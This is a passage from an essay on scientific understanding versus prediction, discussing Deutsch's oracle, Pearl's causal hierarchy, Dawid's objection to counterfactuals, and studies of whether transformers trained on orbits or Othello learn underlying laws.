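Hubert and Malfatti argue that even the highest conceivable degree of understanding doesn't require a theory to predict evidence that nobody used to build it. They imagine that physicists unify quantum field theory and general relativity in a theory called T, which has 23 fundamental constants and makes many successful novel predictions. A thousand years later, other physicists find a theory, T\*, that has the same observable consequences as T but only three constants. T\* predicts only what people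 already expected, but it would be odd to deny that it provides better understanding than T.

Hubert and Malfatti still give prediction a role in understanding. They think that someone who expects the earth to cool soon, when it will warm, does not understand climate change. On their view, successful predictions contribute to understanding indirectly, by giving scientists good reasons to accept a theory. The reasons for accepting T would presumably also be reasons to accept T\*, because the two agree on every observation.

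The example is a convincing argument that understanding can improve without any new predictions, but it doesn't establish that the improvement comes from explanation. T\* probably takes fewer bits to state than T, so it also compresses the data better. Someone who thinks understanding is compression can therefore accept everything Hubert and Malfatti say about the two theories.

### Deutsch's oracle

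In "The Theory of Everything", a chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives us an "oracle" that can predict the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. If we gave it the design of a spaceship and the details of a test flight, it could predict how the ship would perform. But it couldn't design the ship, and if it predicted an explosion, it couldn't tell us how to prevent one. We would still have to work that out ourselves, and to do so we would need to understand how the ship was supposed to work.

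Deutsch adds that we already have such an oracle, the physical world, which gives us the result of any experiment we carry out. The imaginary oracle would therefore replace laboratories and test pilots, but not theories. He also claims that a formula for the planets' positions expresses no more understanding of their motions than an archive of recorded positions, even though the formula covers infinitely many more cases. Anyone who equates understanding with compression would reject this, since the formula is far shorter than the archive.

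One reply is that people could get an explanation from the oracle by asking it enough questions. Suppose a ship has 1,000 parts and explodes because one of them is faulty. Engineers could ask whether the ship would still explode if they replaced half of the parts with sound ones. The answer would show which half contained the fault, and they could find the faulty part in about ten questions by halving the group each time. They would then know what the explosion depended on and how to prevent it. The oracle's answers cover every possible intervention, so on Woodward's account they seem to contain everything an explanation needs.

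Deutsch could answer that the engineers supplied the crucial idea that a single faulty part might be responsible. Without such ideas, they would have to search blindly. A ship whose design involves 1,000 yes-or-no choices has 2^1000 possible versions, or about 10^301. Checking a million versions every second since the Big Bang would have covered only a tiny fraction of them.

Deutsch (2016) makes a stronger claim, that "strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist". To test a theory, people need to know which variables could spoil the experiment, and a testable theory must explain at least that much. The engineers would need similar knowledge just to describe the test flight properly to the oracle.

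If the number of questions were unlimited, even a blind search would eventually succeed. The complete list of answers would settle what every experiment's outcome depends on, but no person could take it in. On Khalifa's and Strevens's accounts, nobody would understand anything through the list until they had found an explanation in it and knew or grasped that explanation. So the reply is right that the oracle's answers would be enough to work out a great deal about causes, but someone would still have to find the explanations, as Deutsch says.

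In practice, explanations matter partly because forecasts are incomplete. Deutsch gives the example of forecast wind that might come from a nearby area of high pressure or a more distant hurricane. People who know it is a hurricane can take more precautions. Deutsch concedes that for uses such as weather forecasting, an oracle that only makes predictions might be almost as satisfactory as an explanatory theory if its forecasts were complete and perfect.

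### A benchmark for scientific understanding

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose a test that combines several of these ideas. The group includes de Regt and the computer scientist Tom Claassen. They argue that people already judge each other's understanding by what they can do, for instance in exams, and that the same standard should apply to machines. Their test has three kinds of questions:

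- What-questions ask for information, such as the charge of the electron.
- Why-questions ask for an explanation. Some ask for a comparison, such as why one patient got better with a treatment and another did not.
- What-if questions ask how things would differ under other conditions. One example is what would happen to the period of a weight bouncing on a spring if someone changed the spring's stiffness. (It would halve if the spring were four times as stiff.) Another is what would happen if the spring broke.

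Barman and colleagues call the answers to all what-if questions "counterfactual inferences". A reviewer objected that what-if questions might be enough on their own. Barman and colleagues replied that a test with only what-if questions would give no credit to someone who could explain a phenomenon but not reason about changes to it, and so couldn't measure progress towards understanding. Including what-questions also partly addresses the complaint in *Understanding Physics* (2021) that de Regt's account leaves them out.

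The proposed score counts correct answers and gives different weights to different questions. In the gas example, the choice of weights can decide who scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten questions of each kind. The student gets 8 what-questions, 8 why-questions and 1 what-if question right, and the engineer gets 8, 3 and 9. With equal weights the engineer wins by 20 points to 17, but if why-questions count double, the student wins by 25 to 23. Separate scores for each kind of question would show that the student is better at why-questions and the engineer at what-if questions, which any single total would hide.

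Barman and colleagues also want to measure whether a teacher, human or machine, can pass understanding on. Krenn and colleagues had earlier proposed that a referee compare a teacher's explanations with a student's, and credit the teacher with understanding if the referee couldn't tell them apart. But the explanations might be indistinguishable because both are wrong. Barman and colleagues would test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions each time, and test the teacher separately.

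A high score would show that someone can recall facts, give explanations and reason about changes in one area of science. As with other benchmarks, it would show less if the questions and answers were already public, and Barman and colleagues recommend limiting access to them. In an interview for Brain Inspired's *Understanding in Machines and Humans* (2025), de Regt said that measuring understanding by answers alone, as this test does, gives up his own account's requirement that the agent have an intelligible theory. De Regt was still hesitant to say that a machine with the right answers would really understand.

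The 2024 paper called on scientists to write the questions and did not include a finished test. In the November 2025 Brain Inspired interview, de Regt said the group was still building the benchmark, starting with physics, and had a website where experts could submit questions and answers. The group had also written a follow-up paper that classifies the questions in more detail.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes WhatIfBench, a test made up entirely of what-if questions, which evaluates the explanations that language models give. The questions come from public sources such as xkcd's *What If*, Quora and a forum about alternate history, and range from science and technology to history and geopolitics. Nobody can check an answer about an alternate history by experiment, as they could with the weight on the spring, so a grader has to judge whether the explanation is good.

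## Counterfactual questions and what data can settle about them

Alternate history is an extreme case, because nobody can run a different past. Records alone can answer some other what-if questions, experiments can answer more, and a few stay open whatever experiments people run. Judea Pearl and others have developed a mathematical theory for telling these kinds of questions apart and for working out what people have to assume when their data can't provide an answer.

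### Seeing, doing and imagining

The theory describes a phenomenon with a structural causal model, a set of equations that produce each variable from its causes and from unobserved factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as having four parts:

- the variables that the model accounts for
- background variables, whose values come from outside the model
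- one equation for each variable the model accounts for, which computes its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables
- probabilities for the background variables, which are the model's only source of chance

In one of their examples, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to an imaginary disease. 95% of the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and none of the non-resistant patients do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. X = 1 means that a patient takes the drug, and Y = 1 means that the patient survives.

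An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Giving everyone the drug, written do(X = 1), overrides the doctors' choices but doesn't change who is resistant or how the drug works.

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining:

- Seeing: how many of the patients who take the drug survive? In symbols this is P(Y = 1 | X = 1), and the answer is 74%.
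- Doing: how many patients would survive if everyone took the drug? This is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), and the answer is 25%.
- Imagining: a patient went without the drug and died. Would this patient have survived with it? This is P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), where Y₁ is the outcome the patient would have had with the drug. The answer is 2%.

The drug looks good in the records because doctors give it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, who are all resistant. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But 40% of all patients would survive if nobody took the drug, and fewer would survive if everyone did. Under the doctors' current policy, 44% survive. A trained model could match both recorded survival rates exactly and still mislead a health official, much as the pneumonia models could have misled a hospital.

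Woodward's what-if questions about interventions belong to the level of doing, while strict counterfactuals belong to that of imagining because they combine what happened with a condition that did not hold.

### Same records, different experiments

Suppose a log records two variables, X and Y, which are each 0 or 1. In one world, X is a fair coin and Y copies it, with an error 20% of the time. In another world, Y is the fair coin and X copies it, with the same error rate. Both worlds produce the same frequencies:

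| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 40% | 10% |
| X = 1 | 10% | 40% |

The best way to predict Y from X is to guess that they are equal. This guess is right for 80% of held-out pairs, whether Y copies X or X copies Y. Suppose someone sets X to 1. If Y copies X, Y will be 1 with probability 0.8, but if X copies Y, setting X has no effect on Y, so Y will still be 1 with probability 0.5.

An experiment would quickly distinguish the two worlds. If someone set X to 1 a hundred times, Y would be 1 about 80 times in one world and about 50 times in the other. More records of the same kind would not help, because every frequency in them is the same in both worlds. Preferring the shorter description would not help either, because the two sets of equations are equally long and give the data the same probability.

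The imaginary world in which the barometer's needle drives the pressure is a three-variable version of this example. Suppose low and high pressure are equally common, and the needle and the weather each match the pressure on 90% of days, with storms after low pressure and fair weather after high. If the needle drove the pressure instead, with the same error rate, the harbour master's log would look the same. But if someone pushed the needle down, a storm would follow 82% of the time in that world and only 50% of the time in ours.

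### Same experiments, different counterfactuals

Experiments have limits too. Let N be a fair coin flip that nobody sees. In one model, Y = X xor N, which means that Y is 1 when exactly one of X and N is 1. In another, Y = N, so X has no effect on Y.

| Hidden coin | Y = X xor N | Y = N |
|---|---|---|
| N = 0 | Y is 0 if X = 0, and 1 if X = 1 | Y is 0 either way |
| N = 1 | Y is 1 if X = 0, and 0 if X = 1 | Y is 1 either way |

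In both models, Y will be 1 half the time whatever value an experimenter gives X, so a trial with a million participants would show no average effect of X.

Suppose someone then observes a case with X = 0 and Y = 0, and asks what Y would have been if X had been 1. Pearl's method for answering has three steps:

1. Abduction. Use what happened to work out the background variables. In both models, X = 0 and Y = 0 together imply that N = 0.
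2. Action. Replace the equation for X with X = 1, and keep N as it was.
3. Prediction. Compute Y from the changed equations. In the xor model Y would have been 1, and in the other model it would have been 0.

The models give opposite answers with certainty, although no experiment on X could favour either model. Bareinboim and colleagues give an equivalent example in which X is a medical treatment and Y is survival. In one model the treatment has no effect, while in the other it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. If a treated patient dies, the first model implies that the patient would have died without the treatment too, and the second implies that the patient would have survived without it.

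Abduction usually gives probabilities instead of certainties. In the imaginary disease, about 48,300 of every 100,000 patients go without the drug and die, and only 1,050 of these are resistant. Learning that a patient died untreated therefore lowers the probability of resistance from 25% to 2.2%. In the action step, we give this patient the drug. Only resistant patients survive it, so the prediction step gives a 2.2% probability that the patient would have survived. To predict survival if everyone took the drug, we skip abduction and use the original 25%.

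### The causal hierarchy theorem

Both pairs of models are typical. According to Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem, for almost any structural causal model there is another that matches it on everything at one of the three levels but differs on something at the next. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models with the same observed variables has zero probability of being an exception. Even unlimited data from one level would therefore leave some questions at the next level open.

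Observational data alone never determine what would happen if someone intervened on a variable. If the variables in a model are related, a rival model in which one hidden factor sets them all reproduces every recorded frequency, although none of the variables affects another. If they are unrelated, a rival model can add an effect that leaves the frequencies unchanged.

For the step from interventions to counterfactuals, the proof takes two settings of the background variables that lead to different responses and swaps those responses in a small share of cases. The swap changes which individuals respond in which way, but not the overall results of any experiment.

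This second step has exceptions when the outcome involves no chance. If Y always equals X, experiments show exactly what Y would have been in any particular case. The theorem measures what share of all possible models are exceptions, not how often they occur in nature. Scientists may meet them fairly often, since many physical laws are close to deterministic at everyday scales.

Many questions about individual cases can still be answered despite the theorem. The harbour master can be sure that last Tuesday's storm would have come even if the needle had been stuck, because he or she knows how barometers work. An experiment showing that pushing the needle has no average effect would not be enough, because the xor model has no average effect either.

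### What assumptions can add

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe their field as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and say it needs assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics. Many of these assumptions concern which variables directly affect which, and researchers often draw them as a causal diagram, with an arrow for each direct effect. The missing arrows are the strong assumptions, because each one rules out a direct effect.

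In the imaginary disease, suppose an analyst has only the records, but knows that doctors decide on the basis of blood pressure and nothing else related to survival. Patients with the same blood pressure are then comparable whether or not they took the drug. The analyst can compare them within each blood-pressure group and weight the groups by their size. With Z = 1 for high blood pressure, this gives

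P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = 1) P(Z = 1) + P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = 0) P(Z = 0)

= 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25

All four numbers on the second line come from the records, and the result is the same as we would get from an experiment. If doctors had also relied on something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient looked, the same formula could give a wrong answer, and we might not be able to tell from the records.

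Other assumptions help researchers find the arrows in a causal graph. Papineau (2025) discusses two principles for inferring causes from correlations. Under the causal Markov condition, roughly, variables are correlated only if one causes the other or they share a cause. Under the faithfulness condition, causal connections always produce correlations and never cancel out exactly. Suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two coins lands heads. The coins are uncorrelated overall, but each is correlated with the bell. If there are no hidden common causes, both conditions hold only if the coins affect the bell.

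These principles can't determine the causal direction between two variables that copy each other, because both directions satisfy them. They also rule out the xor model, because in it X affects Y without being correlated with Y. If the xor model were true, researchers who assumed faithfulness would reach the wrong conclusion.

*3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's levels, explains that computing single-case counterfactuals requires structural equations, or at least some of their properties. One useful property is monotonicity, which means that a treatment never harms anyone who would have been fine without it. Assuming monotonicity would rule out the xor model, in which the treatment kills half the patients.

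Whether data can settle a causal question depends on the combination of the question, the data and the assumed model (Bareinboim, 2025).

### Prediction under more varied conditions

Someone who thinks understanding is predictive success can accept all of this and say it only calls for a broader test. On this view, a claim about an intervention is a prediction about an experiment that ordinary held-out data don't include. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) develop a position of this kind in *Causal modelling without counterfactuals and individualised effects*. They treat causal inference as predicting the outcomes of each treatment in a finite population, and argue that all the assumptions this requires are testable.

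Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, supports the same view. The method looks for causes by checking which predictions stay the same when conditions change. Suppose two harbours keep logs. At harbour A, pressure is low on 50% of days and the barometer is right 90% of the time. At harbour B, pressure is low on 30% of days and the barometer is right 70% of the time. At both harbours, low pressure brings a storm 90% of the time and high pressure 10% of the time.

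| What the forecaster knows | Chance of a storm at A | Chance of a storm at B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 34% |
| The needle is low | 82% | 50% |
| The pressure is low | 90% | 90% |
| The pressure and the needle are both low | 90% | 90% |

The method tests every set of variables and keeps the sets whose predictions are stable across harbours, which here are pressure alone and pressure with the needle. It identifies as causes of storms only the variables in every stable set, so it includes pressure and leaves out the needle. If both harbours had the same climate and equally good barometers, every set would be stable, including the empty one, and the method would identify no causes.

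Comparing harbours under varied conditions can therefore separate a cause from a mere indicator without anyone manipulating a barometer. In its basic form, the method assumes that storms arise from their direct causes in the same way at every harbour, however else the harbours differ, and that no hidden factor affects both the storms and the other variables. If these assumptions hold, researchers can keep the chance of naming a false cause below a chosen level, such as 5%, but they need to know enough about harbours to judge whether the assumptions do hold.

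Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a more general connection. They ask what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment. Their theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't alter the parts of the environment that affect its reward. Classifying an image meets this condition, but steering a car does not.
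- No single way of deciding is best whatever the probabilities in the environment are.
- The agent does well after every "local" intervention on any variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and after random mixtures of these interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that adapts without being told must have learned at least as much.
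- The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes.

In almost all such tasks, an agent that always decides optimally must have learned the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that bears on its reward. If its average reward falls slightly short of the best possible, someone could still recover an approximate causal model from its decisions. The errors in that model's probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may omit weak causal links. The exceptions are finely balanced tasks, such as one where a variable changes only the spread of another variable and the reward depends only on that second variable's average.

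The proof works by finding the point at which an agent changes its guess. Suppose an agent has to guess Y without seeing X. Someone tells it that X will be set to 1 with probability q, and that otherwise Y will be set to 0. If Y copies X with a 20% error, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.8q, so the agent should switch its guess from 0 to 1 when q passes 0.625. If X copies Y, the chance is 0.5q, and the agent should never switch. An agent that guessed well in both cases would have to know which one it was in, so an observer who gradually raises q can learn the effect of X on Y from the agent's guesses.

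The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its decisions, taken together, contain the same information as one. The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores this information in a form anyone could read. In this respect the agent resembles Deutsch's oracle, whose answers contain a great deal about causes for anyone who knows what to ask. Richens and Everitt are more optimistic than Deutsch about extracting this information. They recovered causal models from the decisions of simulated agents, and they hope for efficient ways to do the same with real ones.

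The theorem also doesn't show that training on ordinary data produces such an agent. If the data can't settle whether X affects Y or Y affects X, no training method can guarantee good decisions after both kinds of change. Extra data would help. For example, if someone biases Y towards 1 and the frequency of X also changes, then Y affects X. The agent could learn this from X values alone, as long as it knew that the change was made to Y.

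A 2025 follow-up, *General agents contain world models*, extends this work to agents whose actions change their environment. An agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. But an agent that optimizes only for the next step can act optimally without knowing these probabilities. The paper suggests that there may be a hierarchy of agents, similar to Pearl's hierarchy, in which more general abilities require more causal knowledge.

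The objection is therefore largely right about interventions, because good predictions across enough interventions contain the same information as a good causal model. But the "more varied conditions" must include interventions on every relevant variable, even hidden ones. Data from new hospitals or new harbours may include few such interventions, and identifying the missing ones requires causal knowledge.

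An agent's good performance across interventions also cannot show what would have happened in a particular case. Every intervention on X and Y has the same results in the xor model as in the model where Y = N, so an agent could decide perfectly after all of them and behave identically in both models.

### When the varied data don't exist

Scientists often want to know about conditions that nobody has observed. ACE2 is a climate emulator, a trained model that stands in for a much slower simulation. It predicts the atmosphere six hours at a time from inputs that include carbon dioxide, sea-surface temperature and sea ice. In the historical data, carbon dioxide rose while the sea surface warmed, so a model can fit the record well and still get their separate effects wrong.

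This happened with ACE2. When researchers held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level but let the sea surface warm as it actually did, the emulator removed too much of the warming near the ground. Each input had an ordinary value, but the combination was new. Testing on held-out years would not expose this error, because carbon dioxide and sea-surface temperature also rise together in those years.

In October 2026, Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, described a way to correct the emulator without new simulations. They call its outputs counterfactual, but their theory is about interventions. Their method changes the prediction to

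G(x, s₀, z) + Γ(s₀, s)

Here x is the current state of the atmosphere, s is carbon dioxide and z stands for the other inputs. G is the emulator, which now always receives the reference value s₀ for carbon dioxide. Γ is the immediate effect of changing carbon dioxide from s₀ to s, which comes from the known physics of radiation. Yao and colleagues then briefly retrained the emulator on its original data. It could no longer use carbon dioxide as a stand-in for the warmth of the sea, because carbon dioxide now affected the prediction only through Γ.

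The test used a version of ACE2 trained on simulations, so its answers could be compared with those of a physical model. The physics helped most where the original data were least informative. When carbon dioxide varied independently of the sea surface, the average error fell by 32%, from 0.1135 to 0.0775. When carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, the error fell by 18%. Under a milder change, with carbon dioxide held fixed while the sea warmed as usual, the error rose slightly, from 0.0311 to 0.0330.

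Nobody can compare the emulator with a real climate in which carbon dioxide stayed at its 1940 level. The corrected version kept much more of the warming near the ground, as it should if the sea surface still warms. Yao and colleagues present this as a qualitative test.

Their theory also separates cases in which observations are enough from cases in which they are not. A fertiliser dose can illustrate the distinction:

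- If many fields received exactly 20 kilograms and the question is about 20 kilograms, observations are enough.
- If doses varied smoothly between 0 and 50 kilograms and the question is about 23.7, perhaps no field received exactly that amount. Observations are then enough only with a further assumption about the response. Assuming that it changes continuously with the dose would do.
- If the question is about 100 kilograms, the answer depends on an assumption about how the response continues beyond the data, and the observations can't verify it.

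All three cases assume that people know how the dose enters the system and that the dose varies independently of hidden influences on the yield. If the second assumption holds, the records are as good as an experiment for any dose that occurs in them. That assumption clearly failed for the pneumonia patients, whose treatment depended on how much danger doctors thought they were in.

A reader who judges models by their predictions can accurately call the third case an untested prediction, but a held-out score is no reason to believe it. Any confidence in it has to come from what people know about fertiliser or, in the climate example, about radiation.

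### Dawid's objection

In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) accepts that people can study the effects of interventions, but objects to relying on counterfactuals about single cases. He points out that nobody can observe how a patient would have responded to a different treatment, or check a model's assumptions about that response, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

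In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid (2014) contrasts two questions about aspirin. Someone with a headache might ask whether aspirin would help. Someone whose headache has gone after taking aspirin might ask whether the aspirin was the reason. According to Dawid, answering the first question requires only two probability distributions for how long the headache would last, one with aspirin and one without. The person compares them and chooses the better option. Randomised trials can estimate both distributions.

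The question about the past also depends on how the two outcomes are related in each person. Suppose trials show that 70% of headaches go within half an hour with aspirin and 40% without it. Then between 30% and 60% of people would get relief with aspirin but not without it. The figure is 30% if everyone who recovers without aspirin would also recover with it. It is 60% if aspirin helps everyone who would otherwise still have a headache, but prevents relief for some people who would have recovered anyway.

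If someone took aspirin and recovered, the probability that they would still have had the headache without it could be anywhere from 0.3/0.7, or 43%, to 0.6/0.7, or 86%. Larger trials of the same kind would estimate the recovery rates, 70% with aspirin and 40% without, more precisely, but they wouldn't narrow this range. If we assume that aspirin never prevents relief, an assumption called monotonicity, the probability is exactly 43%.

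Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that scientific laws routinely imply counterfactual claims. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different, and people test the law without measuring two currents at once. Pearl also argued that an answer to the question about the past is harmless if it has no practical consequences, and testable if it does, because it will affect future decisions and people can check whether those decisions turn out well.

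Pearl proposed studying aspirin's effect by following the same people through several headaches. If aspirin caused someone's recovery last time, that person should be more likely than average to benefit from it next time. This assumes that people's relevant characteristics stay the same, an assumption Pearl considered testable in principle.

Whether this reply works depends on whether the hidden coin N lasts. If N is a lasting trait, such as a gene, someone with X = 0 and Y = 0 today can try X = 1 tomorrow. Y will then be 1 in the xor model and 0 in the other, so repeated trials on one person settle the question. But if N is a fresh coin flip each day, tomorrow's result gives no information about today's, and both models predict an even chance that Y = 1 whatever X is. People can tell which case they are in by repeating X = 0, since a lasting N would give the same result every time.

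Pearl's dilemma is also less convincing for purely backward-looking decisions. Dawid notes that questions about the causes of past events are common in legal cases. A court's decision about whether a drug caused someone's illness has serious consequences, but later events may never show whether it was right. Dawid thinks some counterfactual reasoning appears unavoidable in such cases, and that people have underestimated how hard it is to model properly.

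The dispute has continued, although the two sides agree on a good deal. Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, recasts causal inference as "assisted decision-making", in which people use outside data to choose an action. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, found this framework compatible in many respects with causal diagrams. They disagree more about whether counterfactuals should guide the treatment of individual patients. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), which Dawid submitted in reply to proposals by Pearl and others, calls their approach "dangerously misguided".

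Dawid's objection is much weaker when the question is about a trained model instead of a patient or a storm. Someone with full access to the model can save its random numbers, change one part of the input and rerun the case with the same random numbers. They can therefore directly check a claim about what the model would have returned.

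## Accurate models tested on questions they were not trained to answer

People can retrain a model as well as rerun it, which gives them another way to find out what it has learned. They can train it to predict something whose rules are already known, then test it on something else that follows from the same rules.

Planetary motion suits this kind of test. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict the planets' positions very accurately, but the ellipses didn't explain why planets move that way, and they were no help with anything except orbits. Later in the century, Isaac Newton proposed that the sun pulls on each planet with a force

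F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses, the tides and the path of a thrown stone all follow from this law together with Newton's laws of motion.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On held-out solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² > 0.9999).

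Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, which means training it a little further on a new task. They gave it the orbits of our own solar system with the true force at 1% of the points, and had it predict the force at the rest. Its predictions were poor. Nobody could work out the full force from an orbit alone, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light stones fall together. To make the test fair, the researchers rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1. A planet at twice its closest distance from the sun should then feel a quarter of that maximum force.

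In a larger version with about 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's answers. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. For comparison, they ran the same search on the answers of a simple method that looked up the two most similar known cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities. It recovered Newton's law every time.

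Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law of gravity for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a formula search is likely to return a different formula for each sample if the network's answers follow no simple law. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the answers don't obey Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network uses five other laws.

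### The inductive bias probe

The network might have learned parts of Newton's mechanics other than force, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some rules over others when many rules fit a small amount of data. An astronomer who sees a few values of an unfamiliar quantity will probably guess that it depends on masses, positions and velocities. The probe checks whether a trained model extrapolates in a similar way.

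The simplest case in the study is a walker on a line with five positions, who starts at position 1 and can step right, step left or stay put. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The probe works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next move in a large number of walks.
2. Flip a coin for each position on the line to give it the label 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of walks with the labels of their final positions.
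4. Have the copy label some other walks.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new coin flips until there are 100 copies.
6. Compare the labels that the copies gave to pairs of walks.

If the network relies on the walker's position, each copy should give the same label to two walks that end in the same place. Two walks that end in different places should get different labels about half the time, because separate coin flips decided them. Each property has its own score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a network that gave every walk the same label would get a perfect score on the first and fail the second.

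The transformer's top prediction for the next move was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different ones. An LSTM, an older network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the weakness was partly due to architecture. In the orbit version, the labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

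Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The networks learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone. After training on 20 million games, all five types of network chose a legal move more than 99% of the time. Yet the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while a transformer not trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves did not make the transformer rely more on the board.

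The researchers suspected that the networks were relying on the list of legal moves instead. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and a network that only has to predict a legal move doesn't need to tell them apart. The results fit this suspicion. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when they allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't, and the other four types of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

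The networks look worse on the probe than in some of the other results. A transformer trained on games correctly identified which player had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch, so predicting moves had taught it something about the board. A network may therefore contain a good deal of information about the board but not use it when it has only 100 examples of a new task.

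### Ellipses or forces

The orbit transformer may have failed simply because it couldn't measure distance accurately, which would make it hard to learn a law that depends on distance. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 10. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned which bins are close together. In its internal codes for the bins, a circular orbit became four blurred clusters.

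Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the actual coordinates instead of bins. Small errors then built up as the network predicted further ahead, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, to teach the network to handle imperfect inputs. With the best settings for each, coordinates gave more accurate predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

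Even then, the network didn't encode forces precisely until the researchers limited it to the two most recent positions. Two are enough in Newton's mechanics. Over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. Suppose the sun is at (0, 0), the planet is at (1, 0) on a circular orbit, and it was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). If a is 1 and Δt is 0.2, gravity shifts it 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

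A network given 100 past positions can fit an ellipse to them, as Kepler did, and continue along the curve without computing the force.

Liu and colleagues applied linear probes to find out which method the networks used. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, with weights chosen to match some quantity as closely as possible. The table shows the approximate R² for the best match.

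| Past positions the network sees | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions also made more accurate predictions, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. But it did not represent the force precisely. Models with the same held-out error can differ in what they have learned. Here, choosing the network with the lower error would have meant choosing the less explanatory one, which used Kepler's method rather than Newton's.

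Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call the original orbit study the "starkest example" of the gap between prediction and explanation. They argue that researchers can't count on extracting explanations from a finished model and should design the training to encourage them. Liu and colleagues' result supports this, since limiting a transformer to two positions in training was enough to make it encode forces. But theyknew to set that limit because they already knew Newton's mechanics. Someone studying a phenomenon with unknown laws would have to guess which restriction to impose, and the prediction error would have misled them.

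There are also reasons to doubt that the two-position network is much of a Newtonian. A linear probe shows that someone can read a quantity off a network, not that the network uses it. The formula above can be rearranged to give the acceleration from three successive positions:

a ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous) / (Δt)²

A network that holds two positions and accurately predicts the third has almost everything a probe needs to recover the force in each direction. To show that the network uses the force, researchers would have to alter its internal representation of the force and check whether its predictions change to match. Researchers did this with the representation of disc positions in the Othello network that Freeborn discusses.

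The orbits were also simpler than those Vafa and colleagues simulated. Every sun had the same mass, whereas theirs varied by up to a factor of ten. Two positions don't show how heavy the sun is, so if its mass doubled, a network trained on one mass would presumably still predict a shift of 0.04 in the example, although gravity would now shift the planet by 0.08.

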